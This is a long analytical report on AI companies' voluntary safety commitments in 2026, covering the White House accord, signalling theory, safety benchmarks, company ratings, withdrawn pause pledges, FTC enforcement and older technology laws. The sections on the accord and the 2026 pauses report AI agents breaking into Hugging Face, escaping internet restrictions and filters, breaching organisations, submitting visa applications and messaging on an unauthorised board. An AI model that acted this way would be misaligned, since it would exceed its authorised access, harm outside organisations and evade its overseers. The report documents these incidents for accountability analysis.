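On 29 September 2026, after the summer's intrusions by AI agents, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign.

The text fits on one page, apart from the signatures. It starts from the belief that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Then it describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

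1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside.
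4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The signatories introduce this list with the words "we believe each company should implement". *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a former negotiator of binding agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, objects that "believe" and "should" make the promise impossible to falsify. A company that never hires an auditor can still believe that it should. If the text had said "each company will hire an auditor by June", anyone could have checked in July. According to the article, "will" appears only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

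The criticism is mostly right, but it overlooks a promise of a sort. In a closing passage, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", though they give no date or measure of success. The accord's clearest promise, to meet regularly to set standards, may also be the riskiest for the companies to keep. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

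The accord also lacks most of what would make it enforceable. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the agreement has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance and no process for certifying companies. The accord doesn't say who the auditors would be or what they must test. Homeland Security Newswire adds that it is less detailed than the 2023 commitments and leaves companies with the same commercial reasons to keep testing more powerful models. The first two layers may also require little new work, since many developers already have internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring.

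The signatories and the administration defend the accord. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews, and said this should give people more confidence in the technology. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Under the text, the four layers could still become law later. Defenders can also point out, as Mondaq does, that independent testing is normal in industries such as finance and health care.

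The best argument for the accord is probably that outsiders can demand that the companies honor it. Before September, a chief executive could say that outside audits were premature. Six companies have now signed a statement calling them critical to a safe future, and they will find it awkward to disown that statement when Congress considers making audits compulsory. The FRONTIER Act already includes similar requirements. But opponents of a law could also cite the accord to persuade Congress that legislation is unnecessary.

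The law may even offer a weak way to enforce these promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when companies broke promises in their privacy policies. A company that advertised independent audits but never commissioned any might face the same kind of case. But a vague promise is hard to prove false, so the accord's wording would help the company here too.

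### Dates for the accord

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which the press usually calls the AI task force. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force has at least responded to a particular failure. Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

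On 3 December, the task force met representatives of the six companies and set the accord's first deadlines. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. CNA (2026) and the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), both quote the White House statement.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 | Still without a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place | Putting the controls themselves into operation |
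| **Internal team** | Form the team | – | First report |
| **External auditor** | Hire the auditor | – | A finished audit |
| **Board committee** | – | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | Acting on what it finds |

These dates are an improvement because anyone can ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. A company that hasn't will have missed a deadline it agreed to a month earlier. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

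The dates are firmest for the easiest steps. Hiring an auditor takes a contract, and forming a team may involve little more than renaming an existing one. For the controls that would stop a model from breaking into another company's computers, the companies have promised only to announce a timeline. A company could meet the December deadline by announcing that its controls will be ready in 2029. The order is also a little strange, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no deadline for completing an audit.

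It also isn't clear who will check that the companies comply. The board committees are supposed to review compliance, but each will be judging its own company. Faisal reports that the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, which is convenient but puts an industry association between the government and the companies. The task force could still act as a monitor. It has to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, or around 1 February 2027, the day after the second deadline. If that report lists which companies hired auditors and whose boards met, the accord will have the public monitoring that the 2023 commitments lacked.

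### Did better-designed promises work better?

The 2023 commitments were broad and vague, with no dates and no monitor. The Seoul promise to publish a framework was specific and had a deadline. It had no official monitor either, but hardly needed one because anyone could see whether a company had published. The accord began with vaguer wording than either. It gained deadlines and a task force nine weeks later, but it was unclear whether the task force would check that the deadlines were met.

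Ten of 16 companies, or 63%, published a framework on time, while the average score for the 2023 commitments was 53%. These figures are hard to compare because the first is the share of companies that published a single document, while the second is an average across 30 indicators, several of them about practices that companies had never promised to disclose.

A more useful comparison covers the nine companies that signed both sets at the start or soon after. The seven that published a framework by the Paris deadline had averaged 70% on the 2023 commitments, while the other two, IBM and Inflection, had averaged 45%. So the companies that kept the well-designed promise were mostly the ones already doing well on the badly designed one. Nine companies are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that whether a promise is kept depends on the kind of company making it as well as on the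 wording.

Specific wording didn't ensure that companies kept their promises in 2023, either. The promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws was among the clearest of the eight, and companies have good reason to advertise a reward they want people to claim. Yet they scored an average of 34% on it, and half scored zero. They scored much higher on describing their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

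Deadlines do seem to help, since the rush of frameworks in February 2025 is hard to explain without one. But that deadline was for writing a document, which is much cheaper than delaying a product. None of the three sets of promises includes a clear case of a company giving up something valuable because it had promised a government it would. The accord's first deadlines won't provide one either, because all six companies can easily afford an auditor and a board meeting. A harder test will come if an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work just before it plans to release a new model.

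## How can safety work be told apart from branding?

Hiring an auditor or publishing a safety framework costs a large AI company little, so careful and careless companies can both afford to do it. Employers face a similar problem with job applicants, since anyone can claim to be a good worker. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that employers can learn something about an applicant from a degree only if good workers find it easier to earn than bad ones do. By the same argument, called signalling, a safety measure helps outsiders identify careful companies only if those companies find it easier to adopt than careless ones do.

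### What a costly act reveals

Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If nine in ten developers of each kind publish a page of safety principles, seeing such a page leaves the odds where they were. But suppose 60% of careful developers, and only 20% of careless ones, let independent researchers test a model before release and publish what they find. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a developer offering this access is careful is

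(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

A careless developer would hesitate because the researchers are likely to find more wrong with its model. Say the testing costs a careful developer $10 million in fees and delays, and a careless one $60 million. If a reputation for safety is worth $30 million, only the careful developer will pay for it. In general, an act separates the two kinds of firm when

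cost to a careful firm < value of the reputation < cost to a careless firm

An act helps distinguish careful firms from careless ones if it costs a careless firm more, even if it isn't very expensive. A $50 million advertising campaign costs both kinds of firm the same, so it mainly shows that the firm can afford it.

A delayed release can pass this test. Both developers lose sales, but in return the careful one gets the lower accident risk it wants. Turning down revenue works the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

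Consumer products offer smaller tests of the same kind. In *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney worry that companies are borrowing the vocabulary of caregiving to sell chatbots. They argue that discouraging people from using one is often the more caring thing to do. Their article is an opinion piece with no data, but a company does lose business when it sends a dependent user away, unlike when it merely calls its chatbot caring.

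### When a costly act misleads

Some sacrifices also have a commercial motive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model, citing the risk of misuse, and released the model in stages, finishing in November. The delay gave researchers time to look for harm, but it also brought OpenAI much publicity, which some critics suspected was the aim. A company that limits a powerful model to a few customers today may be worried about misuse, or it may lack the computing power to serve more.

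A company's conduct in one area also shows little about its conduct in others. After Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, interviewers pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, and said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's refusal was costly and may well have been sincere, but it didn't give the company control over every military use of its system.

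If a reputation for safety becomes valuable enough, careless firms will pay for it too. At $80 million in the example above, both developers would accept outside testing. (The testing might still be worth having for what it finds.)

The absence of a signal doesn't prove much either, since companies have reason to keep some precautions secret, such as how they protect model weights. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but researchers disagree about how to make AI safe. The accusation of safety-washing could therefore become a "bludgeon" against anyone who prefers a different approach. It is fairer to hold a company to its own claims than to one school's idea of safety research.

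### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Companies often support their safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can use to score many models. If a score rises but any larger model would also have scored better, the company may be presenting ordinary technical progress as safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often this could happen.

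They first needed a single measure of general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test so that its average was zero and its variance was one. Otherwise a test with widely spread marks would have dominated the rest. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

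capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled score on each test and w is the weight of that test. This one number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests, because a model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

Next, they turned the safety scores round where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They ranked the models by safety and by capability and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. For n models, where d is the gap between a model's two ranks, the formula is

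ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared gaps add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. A value near 1 means the safety test ranks models in much the same order as a capability test would. A negative value means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

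| Safety test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
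| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, and whether a benchmark did so could depend on a small choice of metric. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers sometimes measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better). For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 98% confidence is overconfident but scores about 0.10, because the Brier score also improves when a model gets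 more answers right. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a purer measure of calibration.

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer for somebody asking about medicines, whatever the reason. But the company can't credit the gain to special safety work, because it would probably have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good.

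The models they tested, such as Llama 3, are now outdated, so it matters whether the pattern holds for newer ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and partly confirmed the pattern. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

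They also found that tests meant to measure the same kind of safety often rank models differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), an analysis of eight benchmarks and 134 models, offers one explanation. A single "safety" trait accounted for only 47% of the variation in scores, while three traits accounted for 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests. A model that refuses more often does better on tests of harmful requests and worse on a test that penalises needless refusals, so a company could make its model look safer by choosing which results to publish.

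Safety tests for AI agents, which act on their own, have the same problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though it can't tell safe from unsafe. Whether scores on this test tracked capability depended on the metric. The audit is exploratory and ran each model only once per benchmark. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks looked strong with seven models but disappeared with 18, so comparisons of only a few models may be unreliable.

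A single safety score is weak evidence about a model. A company makes a better case if it explains what the test measures, reports poor results, and compares the model with an equally capable one without the safety training.

### Rating the companies

Several groups rate companies as well as models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on AI, grades companies' overall safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies' safety frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much companies disclose about building and selling their models.

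| Rating | Companies | Method | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Future of Life Institute** | 9 | Seven experts grade evidence on 37 indicators | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |
| **Stelling and colleagues** | 12 | Researchers score each framework on 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| **Wan and colleagues** | 13 | Researchers score disclosures out of 100 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

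In the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised, though neither makes a product safer. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before most of the summer's incidents came to light.

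Companies complain that such ratings miss much of what they do. When the institute published an earlier edition in July 2025, Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* that its approach to safety extended well beyond what the index captured. The complaint is partly fair, because the institute concedes that it cannot assess spending on protecting model weights. On many other indicators, a company could address the problem by publishing more about its work.

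Overly demanding criteria don't fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop theirs, but a company that combined the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Many frameworks also leave important steps vague, with phrases such as "may consider" for pausing development. The scores cover only what companies had written by late 2025, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents.

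The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the index added new indicators and companies, and partly because some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. IBM scored 95, yet it was one of the six companies that missed the Seoul deadline for a framework on severe risks, so a company's openness about matters such as training data doesn't show how it handles those risks.

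The two broad indexes are most consistent about which companies do badly, with xAI and Mistral near the bottom of both. A poor result from two different methods is fairly convincing, more so than a good one, since even the top grade for overall safety was only a C+.

### What companies mean by safety

Companies' own writing is the easiest evidence to obtain. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. They examined what each document covered and how its wording presented the company and everyone else. The companies assigned responsibility for safety to nearly everyone, including users, governments and civil society, but were much vaguer about who would answer for harm once it had happened. They supported regulation in general but wanted it to be, in Anthropic's word, "surgical", and Google urged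 governments to be cautious about new liability rules.

This kind of analysis depends on interpretation, and De and colleagues did not compare the documents with the companies' conduct. A company can also say in good faith that safety is a shared responsibility. Failing to say who will pay for which harms is more telling than that language, because a company that does specify this has taken on a real cost.

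In a second study, Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They examined the websites, technical documents and chatbots of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Their university, George Washington University, summarised the results in *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025). None of the four websites identified who was accountable for harm caused by the chatbot. Only OpenAI and Google mentioned responsible AI or anything similar.

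Their other findings are weaker. Terms connected with responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words in three companies' technical documents, but a document can describe months of safety testing without using those terms. The chatbots also gave vague answers about fairness and democratic values. The researchers took this as a sign that these principles were missing from the chatbots' training, but a chatbot's answers are not reliable evidence of how it was trained.

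Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that more organisations are adopting responsible-AI policies, but that this work is not keeping pace with AI deployment. This broader trend is consistent with both studies.

### Promises that companies took back

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be provided over four years. The promise seemed to show that OpenAI was serious about safety, since it could have used that computing power to train or run its products. But OpenAI didn't have to provide the computing power up front, and no outsider could check whether it did so later.

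The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

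Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it could have been much smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it pledges 20% of them to its safety team over four years. If it uses 100 units in the first year and its use triples every year after that, it will use 4,000 units in all, and the safety team's 20 units will be 0.5% of the total. OpenAI never made clear how it would calculate the 20%, and few people who heard the figure would have thought of this reading.

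Anthropic's best-known promise, made in the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, was to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

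Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do frontier research. Anthropic also argued that the danger points were harder to define than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act.

The first argument is serious and could be right, depending on whether competitors, customers and governments would respond to a pause by a leading company. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023. People valued the pledge because it seemed to commit Anthropic to stopping even when that would hurt the company, and Anthropic benefited from their trust for more than two years before removing that commitment. In the meantime, it accepted some burdens under the policy, such as the stricter safeguards it added when it released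 Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It is reasonable to give the company credit for those safeguards but not for the pledge to pause.

The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and one of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report is a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a durable replacement.

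Tying safety to competitors' behaviour can also let risk build up in a way that a fixed limit would stop. Several frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues, measure a model's risk relative to what rivals have already released. If each company allowed itself to add up to 10% to the risk already on the market, each release would look modest, but ten releases that each added the full 10% would raise the total risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰).

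By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The institute points out that each offer depends on many companies in several countries, including China, all stopping together under terms that nobody has defined. Until that happens, the offers don't require the companies to slow down.

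### The pauses of 2026

Several companies did stop work in 2026, without waiting for such an agreement.

| When it became public | What the company stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| **18 August** | OpenAI: training aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| **31 August** | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations, and some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests |
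| **25 September** | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent had got past internet restrictions during training |
| **28 September** | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests |

Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* give the dates and details of the first pause, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives those of the second. METR's investigators reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's breaches dated back as far as April, and Anadolu Agency reported them when Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July.

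Pausing training sets a company back because rivals gain time, but the company can keep selling its existing models, so it loses less than it would by withdrawing a product. Most of these pauses also followed an incident. Even a careless company would probably stop for a while after its agents attacked another firm, if only because a second attack during an official investigation would be disastrous. The pauses therefore show that the companies respond to serious failures, but they don't show much about how careful the companies were beforehand.

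Reports differ somewhat on what prompted September's wider pause. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that had got past a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, the company acted after something had gone wrong. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

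OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in the companies' favour. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had found the problem in its own tests, before releasing the model to the public. A careless company would have been tempted to release the model anyway. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the earlier incidents, and releasing a model with a known fault of the same kind would have been legally dangerous. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model was otherwise ready to sell.

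Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so the claim also supported his argument. It would be much stronger if Meta published the test results and the original release date. A pause by any AI company would be more convincing if the company had announced in advance what would trigger it and someone outside confirmed that the company had fixed the problem. The embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September might eventually provide that confirmation.

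### What happens if a safety claim is false?

Signalling works better when false claims carry a penalty. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It also expects a business to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer would therefore need test results before advertising a model as unable to help with biological weapons.

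Two Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases from late 2024 come close to safety-washing. The FTC alleged that Evolv Technologies had exaggerated how well the AI-based scanners it sold to schools could detect weapons. One scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. IntelliVision advertised its facial-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, and it settled after the FTC said it lacked evidence for that claim. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

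Investors also have some protection. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. The firms paid $400,000 in total. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges too. In 2025 they accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that human workers were actually making.

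These cases involved fairly concrete claims. A company that says it is "deeply committed to safety" faces much less legal risk, because courts often treat such language as puffery, or praise too vague for anyone to rely on. But that defence has limits. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record and commitment to safety. A federal judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. The statements included accident rates, which the shareholders could compare with the facts. In a suit against an AI company, its published test results or promised safeguards could be checked in the same way.

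The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under section 5. It generally has to obtain an order against the company first, then seek fines if the company breaks it. Those fines can be large, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over breaches of an earlier privacy order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the commission's main way of getting money back for consumers quickly. A developer that isn't already under an order therefore has less to fear from its first false claim, apart from publicity and private lawsuits.

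The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over internal documents, which none of the groups that rate them can do. With those documents, it could compare what a company's staff knew about a model with what the company told its customers. On 30 September 2026 an official of the commission confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law, and the commission's chairman also helps lead the White House task force working with the same companies on their voluntary accord.

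## How did earlier technology laws and industry codes turn out?

Most AI rules are too new to judge, but researchers have had decades to measure the effects of some older technology laws and industry codes. Five useful comparisons are American laws on spam, data breaches and car safety, Europe's rules on consent to online tracking, and a voluntary code for the chemical industry. At least one of these saved many lives, while at least one seems to have made no difference to the thing it was best known for.

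### The CAN-SPAM Act and the spam filter

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, when nearly half of all email was spam and legislators feared that people would stop using email. The act allowed unsolicited advertising but required commercial emails to have honest subject lines and sender details, a postal address and a working way to opt out. Senders had ten business days to honour an opt-out request. The act also overrode state spam laws, including a stricter California law that would have required advertisers to get permission before emailing anyone.

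Large online merchants mostly obeyed the CAN-SPAM Act. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) reports that, of 100 checked, all offered an opt-out and 89% honoured it. Compliance was much lower in samples of spam. MX Logic, a filtering company, found that compliance among unsolicited emails never rose above 7% in any month of 2004, according to SC Media's *Spam proliferates despite year old can spam act*. In 2006 it never reached 1%, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*. MX Logic sold filters, so it had some interest in the law looking weak. But an academic study that rated emails by hand also found low compliance, which fell from 14.3% six months after the act took effect to 5.7% two years later.

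Kigerl (2009) reports those last figures in *CAN SPAM Act* but points out that they can't show what the act changed, because nobody had measured compliance before it. He therefore took about 2.07 million spam emails sent to bait addresses between 1998 and 2008, counted them by month, and tested whether the series shifted in January 2004, when the act took effect. He found no detectable change in the volume of spam, or in the share of emails with an opt-out or a postal address. Honest subject lines became rarer, but that result is shaky because the decline began around 2002 and Kigerl's software often classified subject lines differently than a human reader did. He also concedes that spam was growing so fast that the trend could have hidden a modest effect of the law.

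The people the act was really aimed at were hard to find. The FTC listed three hurdles in spam cases: identifying the spammer, proving that he was responsible, and getting any money out of him. By 2005 spammers were sending most of their messages through other people's hijacked computers. In a later study of 5.5 million messages, Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, found that less spam followed months with more prosecutions or convictions, while fines made no visible difference. He suggests that many spammers could simply afford the fines. (These are correlations, and an odd one among them is that news of spammers being detained preceded more spam.)

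Filtering was mostly responsible for reducing the spam that people see. When FTC staff tested two free email services in 2005, the filters blocked 86% and 95% of spam. The FTC gave law enforcement some of the credit for consumers receiving less spam than in 2003, but better filters would have produced the same fall without enforcement. Google now says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, a figure that outsiders can't easily check. Spammers still send a lot of email, though most people don't see it. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, counted 45% of the world's email as spam in 2025.

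Google has also, in effect, become a regulator. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses must prove who they are, let people unsubscribe with one click, and act on the request within two days. These rules are much stricter than the ones Congress imposed, and far easier to enforce, because Google can refuse to deliver a sender's email without having to find him or take him to court.

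### Cookie banners

European law requires websites to get visitors' consent before storing tracking cookies on their devices. This requirement comes from an older e-privacy directive, but since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has defined valid consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The rules were meant to let people control who tracked them across the web. Under the GDPR, national authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

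Under the GDPR, people got consent banners. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) ran a program in September 2019 that visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom. It found 680 that used one of the five leading consent tools, which are ready-made software for showing a banner and recording the answer. The researchers checked these sites against three minimal conditions: visitors had to agree actively, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

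In an experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page of a consent pop-up raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample is small, but sites have an obvious commercial incentive not to comply.

News sites were no better. Soe, Nordberg and colleagues examined 300 consent notices from news outlets by hand in *Circumvention by design* (2020). The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that they found "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards a choice, in 297 of them. This category is broad, so the figure is not a count of legal breaches.

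Online tracking fell a little. One study that Nouwens and colleagues review found that consent tools reduced tracking on 2,000 busy websites, but that 90% of the sites still used cookies that could identify a person. Another found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors just after the GDPR took effect, but had returned to the old level by the end of 2018.

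This failure is surprising because anyone with a browser can see a bad cookie banner. But there are millions of websites and few officials, and complaints about the largest technology companies often have to go through the authority in Ireland, where many have their European headquarters. Enforcement did work against Google. France fined the company €150 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them, a case that *Cookiescanner* (2023) cites, and within months Google was offering Europeans a button to reject everything. The French regulator could act without waiting for Ireland because it used France's national e-privacy rules.

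The European Commission has since proposed letting people set their preference once, for example in their browser, and requiring websites to respect it. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported in June that, after intensive lobbying, the member states wanted to delete this provision. The Council's position, announced in October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026), leaves it out, as a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), confirms.

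Instead, the Council would list more situations in which sites need no consent, such as measuring audiences and keeping devices secure, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The German report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* adds that a site would have to wait four months before asking the same person again. According to the same report, the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, so the browser setting could still return. If the Council's version passes, there will be fewer banners partly because sites will need consent in fewer situations, so counting banners will overstate what the reform achieves.

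### Telling people that their data is gone

Until July 2003, a company could usually keep a theft of personal data secret. California's breach-notification law, which took effect that month, required organisations to tell Californians when someone had stolen certain unencrypted personal data about them, such as names together with Social Security numbers.

In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 Californians to say that criminals had obtained their records. People in other states had been exposed too, but ChoicePoint at first sent notices only where the law required it. After other states' attorneys general protested, it notified roughly 110,000 more people. By 2009, most states had passed laws like California's.

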